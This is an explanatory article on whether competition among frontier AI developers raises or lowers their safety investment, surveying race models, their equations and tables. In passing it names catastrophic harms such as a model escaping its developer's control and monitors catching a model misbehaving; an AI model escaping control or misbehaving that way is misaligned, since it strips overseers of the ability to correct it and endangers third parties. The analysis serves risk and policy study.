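# Competition among frontier AI developers and investment in safety

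## What competition and safety investment mean here

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. They also spend some of their resources on safety, including testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and studying how to keep more capable systems under human control. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how growing competition affects this work. A competition authority might have reason to allow a merger of two developers that it would otherwise block if rivalry makes companies careless, but it should block the merger with more confidence if rivalry makes them careful.

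Theory alone does not settle the question, because changing one assumption can reverse the answer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled companies that each choose how much computing power to put into making their systems more capable. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many companies there are, adding a company makes all of them go faster. If each company instead brings a fixed danger of its own, adding one can make the others slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also leaves customers out of the companies' final payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster. That is a sensible way to study one force, but it excludes the possibility that customers will reward a careful company, which the other side in the debate expects them to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026),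 a survey of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, similarly argues that competition can lead companies to a result none of them wants, but that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change the outcome. Evidence is needed to determine how strong each of these forces is in practice, and it is hard to interpret while "competition" and "safety" can each mean several things.

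### Four things called competition

When people say that competition among developers has grown, they may mean that there are more rivals or that customers can switch between developers more easily. They may also mean that the most capable developer's lead over the next, measured in capability or in months, has narrowed. Or they may mean that the prize, the extra gain a developer expects from reaching a capability before its rivals, has grown.

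Different measures of competition can give different results. Suppose one industry has three developers with equally good models, and another has six developers, one of which is a year ahead of the rest. The second is more competitive by number of companies but much less competitive by size of lead. Its leader could spend three extra months on testing and still launch nine months before anyone else, whereas the same delay would put any of the three equal developers in last place. Ease of switching complicates the comparison further. If the three sell on three-year contracts and the six sell by the month, the leader's customers are free to leave but have no equally good alternative.

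The prize can vary while all of this stays fixed. If the first company to automate AI research expects to stay ahead for good, it could lose nearly everything by delaying a month. If latecomers can sell a similar product at a similar price, it would lose about a month's sales. In an extreme case of Gan's model, every company publishes its discoveries as soon as it makes them. The lead is then zero, but so is the prize, because no company can get ahead. The companies therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

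If a company shortened its safety tests when a rival caught up, that is some evidence of how losing a lead affects safety testing, but very little evidence about whether having six companies is worse for safety than having three.

### Three things called safety

Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm. These resources are hard to convert into one another. For example, delaying a finished model's release for two months of tests adds little to a budget, but it may be the largest sacrifice a company makes for safety that year.

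Even when measured only in money, "more safety" can mean a larger amount or a larger safety share, which is safety investment as a fraction of a developer's total resources. One can rise while the other falls. If a developer has $2 billion and spends $200 million of it on safety, its safety share is 10 percent. If two years later it has $10 billion and spends $500 million on safety, the amount would have grown two and a half times, but the safety share would have halved to 5 percent.

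AI companies normally grow fast enough that their safety spending can rise even as its share of the budget falls. Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing in 2026, up 101 percent from 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). A company that doubles its budget in a year can cut the share it spends on safety by 40 percent and still spend 20 percent more on safety than before.

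Whether absolute or relative safety spending is more informative depends on the kind of safety work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs roughly the same for a company with $2 billion as for one with $10 billion, so the absolute amount is the better guide. Monitoring for misuse takes more work as the number of users grows, so spending should be judged relative to the company's scale. Similarly, if a company trains five times as many models with the same safety team, each model gets a fifth of the attention.

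Neither figure is a probability of harm, and Gan's model shows that this probability can stay high even when safety investment rises sharply. The model covers the period in which AI systems go from automating programming work to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months and devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. Forcing every company to raise its safety share to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent.

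The reason lies in how Gan makes safety knowledge grow. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power at all, and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share *s*, so the speed of learning, relative to its speed at a 5 percent share, is

½ + ½ √(*s* / 0.05).

A share of 25 percent, five times the effort, makes learning about 1.6 times as fast, and the companies are still racing. If the safety share instead stays at 5 percent and all the companies slow down together, so that the same period lasts 69 months, the chance of catastrophe drops to 4.1 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, but the separation between share and risk follows whenever extra safety spending has diminishing returns and safety knowledge takes time to build.

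Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and tests are an imperfect substitute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, that evaluations before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the world. Outsiders can therefore hope to measure mostly effort, such as budgets, headcounts and weeks of testing. A fall in effort is a reason to worry about risk, but it does not measure that risk.

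### Product safety and catastrophic safety

The kind of harm a developer tries to prevent matters as much as how hard it tries. Product safety means protecting against failures that hurt the developer's own customers, who can notice them and leave. Examples include a coding assistant that deletes a client's files and a chatbot that invents a legal precedent. Catastrophic safety means protecting against rare, very large harms that fall mostly on people who are not customers, such as a model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

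A company that neglects product safety loses sales, and outside testers help buyers spot the neglect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gives 5 percent of the weight in its main index to how well a model avoids making things up. None of the nine tests in that index measures how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and a buyer would have little private reason to pay for that information. Bengio and colleagues write that private companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. They add that it remains unclear whether existing liability law would make developers pay.

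The boundary is not clear-cut. Bengio and colleagues' example of a harm to third parties is fake intimate imagery, whose victims may never have used the product. This harm is not a catastrophe in the sense above, but the market punishes it no more reliably than it punishes catastrophic harm. Some work also serves both ends, since a monitor that catches a model misbehaving on a customer's computer may also catch it doing something far worse. Developers also use the word "safety" for different mixtures of the two. The safety framework that OpenAI had published by early 2026 covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, also covered insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs, which clients might discover themselves.

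Total safety spending can therefore be misleading. Suppose a developer spends 7 percent of its resources on product safety and 1 percent on catastrophic safety. Under pressure from a rival with a more reliable product, it raises product safety to 9 percent and cuts catastrophic safety to 0.5 percent. Its total safety share has risen from 8 to 9.5 percent, even though the share for catastrophic safety has halved.

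### Who is at the frontier

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, few organisations could train a comparable language model, and OpenAI was the only one of them offering the general public a chatbot of that quality. Google had described its model, PaLM, in April but had not released it to the public. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, had its own models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, had trained a first version of Claude but had not yet released it. Meta had given researchers access to a large model in May.

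Four years later, several companies sell such models, and their ranking changes within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in mid-November 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind it. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a separate index that combines many tests. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 points on this index and Google's best scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

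A gap in points can be roughly converted into time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that 8 points correspond to about four months. At that rate, Google's 3-point gap in October equals about six weeks, and a thorough round of extra testing might take longer than that.

Two more companies could also count as frontier developers. In August, Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked the new model from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI level with OpenAI's best and behind only Anthropic's. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Meta launched a new family of models in October and said they could compete at the frontier. Forlini adds that Vals, another testing firm, placed one of them first on cybersecurity tasks. Both companies' claims are weaker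 on a broad measure, Artificial Analysis's index. At the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on it and Google the sixth, though a Meta model led one of the nine component tests. There are two, three or five frontier developers, depending on how strictly the term is defined.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow close behind. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before Meta and the start-up Reflection released new American models in October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the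 best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open-weight releases were mostly two to six months behind, so the gap has been fairly stable since 2024.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models vary with the measure. Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of task a model can complete, is 4.4 months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. All these figures compare only released models, and Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lead is therefore less clear-cut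 than theoretical models of racing companies suggest. Still, on Raschka's figures, a developer that held back its best system for three months of further tests might find that an open-weight model was about as good by the time of release.

### Three views

*The race view* holds that when the rewards for being first are very large, extra rivals and narrow leads push every company to invest less in safety than it would like. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) briefly makes this argument. *The innovation view* holds that competitive pressure makes companies improve whatever their customers reward, including safety where customers can see it and care about it. *The common-rule view* holds that the number of rivals matters less than whether one limit or duty binds them all, since a single company that stays outside can undo the restraint of the rest. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said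 he would stay outside a coordinated slowdown.

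## The original race model: why extra rivals and narrow leads cut safety

The standard model behind the race view comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. A journal published the paper in 2016, and other researchers have since added luck, repeated decisions and regulators to the model. People usually cite it for the claim that more competitors mean more danger, which it supports fully in two of the three cases it covers and only partly in the third.

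### How the model works

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

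The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is 1, a team that abandons every precaution gains a lead equal to the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap, so skill, staff and computing power mostly decide the race.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1. For a company, enmity can simply be the profit lost by coming second, without any hostility, so it measures the size of the prize.

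Every team chooses the safety level that gives it the best expected payoff. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Their choices depend on what they know, so the paper solves the model three times: when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

### Why extra rivals cut safety

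Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Take two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both starting at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which raises its expected utility by 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster if that team wins. Since it wins only about half the time, this risk lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

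As both teams cut safety further, winning becomes less valuable because more of the wins end in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, a team's gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005, so both teams stop there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The general result follows in the same way. A small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *se*. The cost of the cut is ε times the team's chance of winning, which is 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

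*s* = μ / (*en*)

whenever μ is less than *en*, and full safety otherwise. With five teams instead of two, and μ and *e* still at 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

In this model, a cut in safety adds ε/μ to a team's chance of winning whether it has one rival or four. But a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to be careful than a team with an even chance. In equilibrium, every team is worse off than if all had kept to full safety. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when there are two teams, and from 0.2 to 0.04 when there are five.

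The model assumes that disaster is certain when a team takes no precautions, which is one reason these percentages are not forecasts. If an AI built without precautions caused a disaster only one time in ten, the same reasoning would lead two teams to drop every precaution, since each would lose little by doing so. The risk would then be 10 percent, and adding three more teams would not change it, because there would be no precautions left to drop.

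### Why narrow leads cut safety

Now suppose that everyone can see everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. The rival can still win, but only by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival has to go below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two amounts are equal. Beyond that point, the rival would do better to undercut it. Solving *s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s* gives

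*s* = Δ / *e*,

or full safety if the lead is at least as large as *e*.

When enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader can spend no more time on safety than the length of its lead. If complete safety took 24 weeks, a developer with a six-week lead (about the gap between Google and the top of Epoch's index in October 2026) could complete a quarter of the precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 75 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it could complete half, because its rival would have less to gain from overtaking it.

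The number of teams matters in this case only because it affects the lead. Among teams with random capabilities, the average gap between the best and the next best is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ and *e* are both 1, the average gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so the average risk rises from 67 to 83 percent. But if the leader is a month ahead of its closest rival, adding another developer that is a year behind does not change the risk.

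### When more teams lower the risk

Most summaries of the paper leave out what can happen when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then knows that it will probably win and can afford to be careful, while a weak team has to gamble. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. If capability matters little, more teams still make things worse. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. If μ is 4, however, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. At μ = 6 it is 2.1 percent for two teams and only 0.5 percent for five.

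A team of a given capability is still less careful when it has more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.5 takes full precautions against one rival but only half of them against four. The risk falls because the winner is likely to be stronger with more teams in the race, and stronger teams take more precautions. When μ is 4, the best of two teams has an average capability of 2.7, and the best of five has an average of 3.3.

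This exception is only limited reassurance, because at an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already about 5 percent. It also requires that teams not know one another's capabilities. If they did in the μ = 4 example, going from two teams to five would raise the risk from 12 to 27 percent. Today's frontier developers are somewhere between these cases, since outside testers quickly rank their released models but cannot see what they haven't released.

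### Whether knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, but their formulas give more mixed results. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, then for five.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
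|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% / 80% | 67% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% / 60% | 33% / 67% | 42% / 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% / 60% | 56% / 72% | 42% / 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% / 0% | 4.7% / 4.0% | 12% / 27% |

The danger is never greatest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, because a team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Learning about rivals usually adds danger when μ is large. If capabilities are secret, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, which is unlikely. If they are public, the winner takes risks whenever its closest rival is just behind, which can easily happen even when both teams are strong. But when enmity and μ are both low, making capabilities public can reduce the danger, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can stop worrying about an unseen competitor.

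The claim weakens further if luck helps decide the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that the first one wins is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. As *m* grows without limit, the original model returns. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, seeing each other's capabilities makes both sides safer.

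Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a race that secrecy made worse. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their model, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

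### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The claim that high enmity raises risk holds up best, since greater enmity raises risk or leaves it unchanged in every later model here that varies enmity. The claim that extra rivals raise risk also holds in several versions. The claim about narrow leads is the least secure, because it depends on what a trailing developer can do and on whether safety slows a developer down.

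The original model's results depend partly on its assumption of a single winner. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains a team less, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take full precautions as *m* approaches zero. But they also let the loser's technology cause harm, which raises the risk because each side then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. In the example with two ignorant teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster under their formula rises from 50 to 75 percent if the winner's and loser's safety count equally. A model in which the loser can also cause harm may be closer to today's market, where several companies release models of similar ability.

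*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a pledge by every competitor to give part of an enormous profit to good causes. The pledge reduces enmity because the winner keeps less of the prize. Suppose the companies pledge half of the prize, and each regards a rival's donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625, and a lead that allowed a quarter of full safety now allows 40 percent.

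#### If safety does not slow a developer down

In the original model, every precaution slows a developer down. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) instead let developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They varied how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable, and computed the equilibria numerically. When safety and performance conflict little or not at all, developers stay safe even if they are equally capable. Self-driving cars may be an example, since few people would buy one that was fast but dangerous. When the conflict is large, which the researchers think is more likely for AI, bringing developers closer together in capability makes them cut safety, much as in the original model.

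In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make the outcome less safe, and giving cheaper computing power to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often does. Backing the more careful company therefore does not reliably reduce the risk in the model.

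#### If developers choose more than once

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that decide again in every period. Each can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is behind may have to deploy its most powerful version to have any chance of winning. In one example, this carries an 11 percent chance of disaster per attempt. Once the state catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1 percent risk.

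A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the trailing state is capable enough to win by gambling. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is too weak to win, the trailing state holds back and a clear lead is safer. The original model does not capture the danger of a trailing state gambling because, when capabilities are public, the trailing team never wins and its recklessness harms nobody. The same pattern holds with three or more states, though in some settings two leaders and one straggler are safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

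Stafford and colleagues also report that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither side deploys the most powerful version when it carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent per attempt. If research reduces that risk to just under 17 percent, both sides always deploy it, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. These results are for the safest equilibrium available, so real competitors could do worse.

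Competitors who make repeated decisions can also respond to one another's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. At intermediate levels of danger, they may settle into either racing or holding back together.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into many rounds and has teams copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. In its main example, careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but may lose everything in a disaster. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the revenue from each round, teams would do better on average if all were careful, provided the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. But careful behaviour tends to spread only when the risk is above 78 percent with two teams, or 94 percent with five. Between 33 percent and the higher threshold,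 teams become careless although care would leave them better off. Extra teams widen this range for a different reason than in the original model, which is that they make it more likely that at least one team is careless and wins.

In a long race, the revenue from each round matters more than the distant prize, and careful teams generally do better unless the risk of disaster is small. Han and colleagues find that teams in such a race can even be more cautious than is good for them. The harm from rivalry therefore depends on whether developers believe that a decisive breakthrough is near.

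#### If customers and regulators matter

Han and colleagues include a simple regulator, which may catch a careless team in any round and deprive it of that round's revenue. This strongly affects behaviour in a long race but makes almost no difference in a short one, because a team that expects to win a huge prize can afford to lose some revenue. To slow such a team down, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk.

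The original model has no customers either. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list customers, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons for companies to make safe products. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these incentives to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. But they questioned whether being first is worth so much. Later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the race may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. If coming second is not much worse than winning, enmity (*e*) is low and the original model's predictions are much less alarming. For example, with five ignorant teams and μ = 1, teams choose full safety once *e* falls to 0.2.

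Another assumption affects how useful the model is to a competition authority. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk. But in their model, a merger removes a competitor and leaves the combined team no stronger than a single one. If two trailing developers pooled their researchers and chips, they might come closer to the leader, which would then cut its safety according to the paper's formula for the case where capabilities are public. New entrants pose the reverse problem, because they hire people and rent computing power that existing developers would otherwise have used. Only newer models with an explicit market structure include this effect.

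## Newer models of how the number of developers changes speed and safety

Unlike the 2013 race model, two economic models from 2026 explicitly include developers' resources. One divides a fixed pool of resources among the competitors, while the other gives each competitor its own computing power.

### Splitting a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, which would harm every firm regardless of who caused it. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes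 to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

This happens because much of what a firm gains from speed comes at its rivals' expense. If two equal firms each move a million dollars from safety to speed, each still has an even chance of winning, but both systems are more dangerous. Yet either firm would have fallen behind if only its rival had moved the money. A single firm that owned the whole pool would have no rivals, so its only reason to hurry would be to enjoy the benefits earlier. As more firms share the pool, each has to win more of the prize from others.

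A small example, simpler than the economists' own model, produces the same pattern. Suppose that *n* firms have equal resources and that each spends a fraction *a* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its part of all spending on speed, and the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0, while a catastrophe costs every firm *D*. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm spends

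*a* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1 + *nD*)

of its resources on speed. If a catastrophe costs a firm as much as the prize is worth, so that *D* is 1, the fraction is 20 percent with two firms, 25 percent with three and 29 percent with five. The total pool stays the same, so the industry's spending on speed rises in the same proportion, as does the chance of catastrophe.

### Racing for something of negative value

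Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. When the number of firms exceeds it, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race for it anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

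In the example with *D* = 1, the critical size is three. With two firms, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely and a 20 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.2. With three firms, both chances are 25 percent, so the expected payoff is zero. With five, each firm has a 14 percent chance of winning safely and a 29 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe, and its expected payoff is −0.14.

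All five firms would do better if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0. But a firm that drops out alone still faces a 29 percent risk from the other four and gives up its chance of the prize. Its expected payoff falls to −0.29, about twice the loss it would expect from staying in. The worse a catastrophe would be for the firms, the fewer firms it takes to reach this point. The critical size in the example is 2 + 1/*D*, which is five firms if the loss from a catastrophe is a third of the prize and barely more than two if the loss is ten times the prize.

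In the economists' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. Below the critical size, the extra resources also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but above it they raise that chance.

Firms' impatience, meaning their preference for earlier gains and later losses, can explain the change of direction. Below the critical size, AGI is a gain on average, so each firm has a reason to hurry. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, which weakens that reason and leaves more for safety. Above the critical size, AGI is a loss on average, so each firm has a reason to delay it by spending less on speed. If all its rivals have become richer too, AGI will arrive soon whatever the firm does, so it gains little by holding back. At the critical size, timing doesn't affect a firm's expected payoff, so extra resources don't change its choice.

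The effect is small in the example. When firms' discount rate equals the rate at which a firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI, doubling every firm's resources lowers the chance of catastrophe from 23.9 to 23.2 percent with two firms but raises it from 26.7 to 27.3 percent with five.

A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few developers, even though it would delay AGI. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. To follow this advice, a regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size. In the example, that depends on how a company's owners weigh the prize against a catastrophe, which is hard for outsiders to find out.

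The kind of competitor matters as well as the number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a public AGI project to the race can improve the outcome in some circumstances if the project puts safety before speed, partly because it makes private firms more cautious.

An earlier paper by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), has a different result about the number of competitors. It models competitors who choose how recklessly to pursue a prize, and begins with the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. In the model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Whether adding a fifth competitor has the opposite effect from adding a second depends on how a model links each competitor's recklessness to its chance of winning and to the harm everyone suffers.

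### When a developer would accept a month's delay

In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a new competitor adds to the industry's total. Each developer chooses what fraction to devote to capability research and keeps that fraction fixed from when programming is automated until AI surpasses human scientists. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

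Because each developer's safety share is fixed, the model is about speed and cannot show whether competition from a new rival would cause a developer to cut that share. Gan fixes the share because the final payoff leaves out customers. A developer that could choose would therefore move its computing power to safety, which real companies have obvious reasons not to do.

Gan measures danger by adding up the risk of catastrophe in each month to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. Delay lowers *H* by giving safety researchers time to learn more before each new capability arrives, but raises it by exposing people for longer to systems that are already dangerous. *V*, the value of a month, is the net reduction in *H* if every developer takes one month longer. A value of 8 percent means that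 *H* falls by 0.08.

Now suppose that *N* equally fast developers share the danger equally, and that one of them considers arriving a month later than the rest.

The benefit of the delay is a lower chance of catastrophe. This developer accounts for only 1/*N* of the danger, so *H* falls by *V*/*N*. A catastrophe at any company would destroy every company's final payoff, so the delay raises this developer's expected payoff by a fraction *V*/*N*. It raises each rival's by the same fraction, but the developer has no reason to count that gain. The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, which the developer therefore ignores.

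The first drawback of the delay is that the payoff comes a month later. Gan assumes that a payoff loses 0.25 percent of its value for each month of waiting, and calls this monthly discount rate *r*.

Delay also lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are tied. The leader can still lose, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model. If *N* developers are tied, a one-month delay lowers the delayed developer's chance of winning by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*).

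To compare this loss with the other terms, we must express it as a fraction of what the developer expects to receive. Let Π be the prize, and let *B* be the value that each surviving developer keeps whether or not it wins. With a 1/*N* chance of the prize, the developer expects Π/*N* + *B*. Multiplying the lost chance of winning by Π and dividing by this amount gives κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + *NB*).

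The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With three developers and a prize worth half of the industry's value, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5. If one rule set the pace for all three developers, none could gain a head start and the pace would take into account the danger to all of them, so only the 0.25 percent a month from discounting would remain.

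The externality adds more than its half a point because it also multiplies the contest term by three. A developer that counted all the danger from its own research would need a reduction of only 2.75 percent a month to accept a delay. In Gan's calculations, removing the externality alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest alone lowers it to 12 percent. Research is much faster with both forces than with either one alone.

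### Two, three and four developers

Adding a developer raises both parts of the hurdle. *Nr* grows because each developer causes a smaller share of the danger and so takes less of it into account. The contest term grows because there is another rival to take the prize from. The industry's total value also grows, which makes the prize a smaller share of it, but not by enough to offset the effect of the extra rival. The table shows Gan's results when the prize is worth three times *B* and the number of developers does not affect the total danger at a given pace.

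| Developers | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four developers, everything outside the fixed safety share goes to research. Adding a fifth does not change the result, because research's share cannot rise any further.

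A large change in the research share causes a much smaller change in the length of the period. In the model, a developer has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace at a given level of capability. Computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore delays the end of the period only from month 18 to month 22.

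The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The forecasters give these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of keeping AI under control. Gan also assumes that developers spend half of their computing power on research, and chooses κ so that three competing developers do so.

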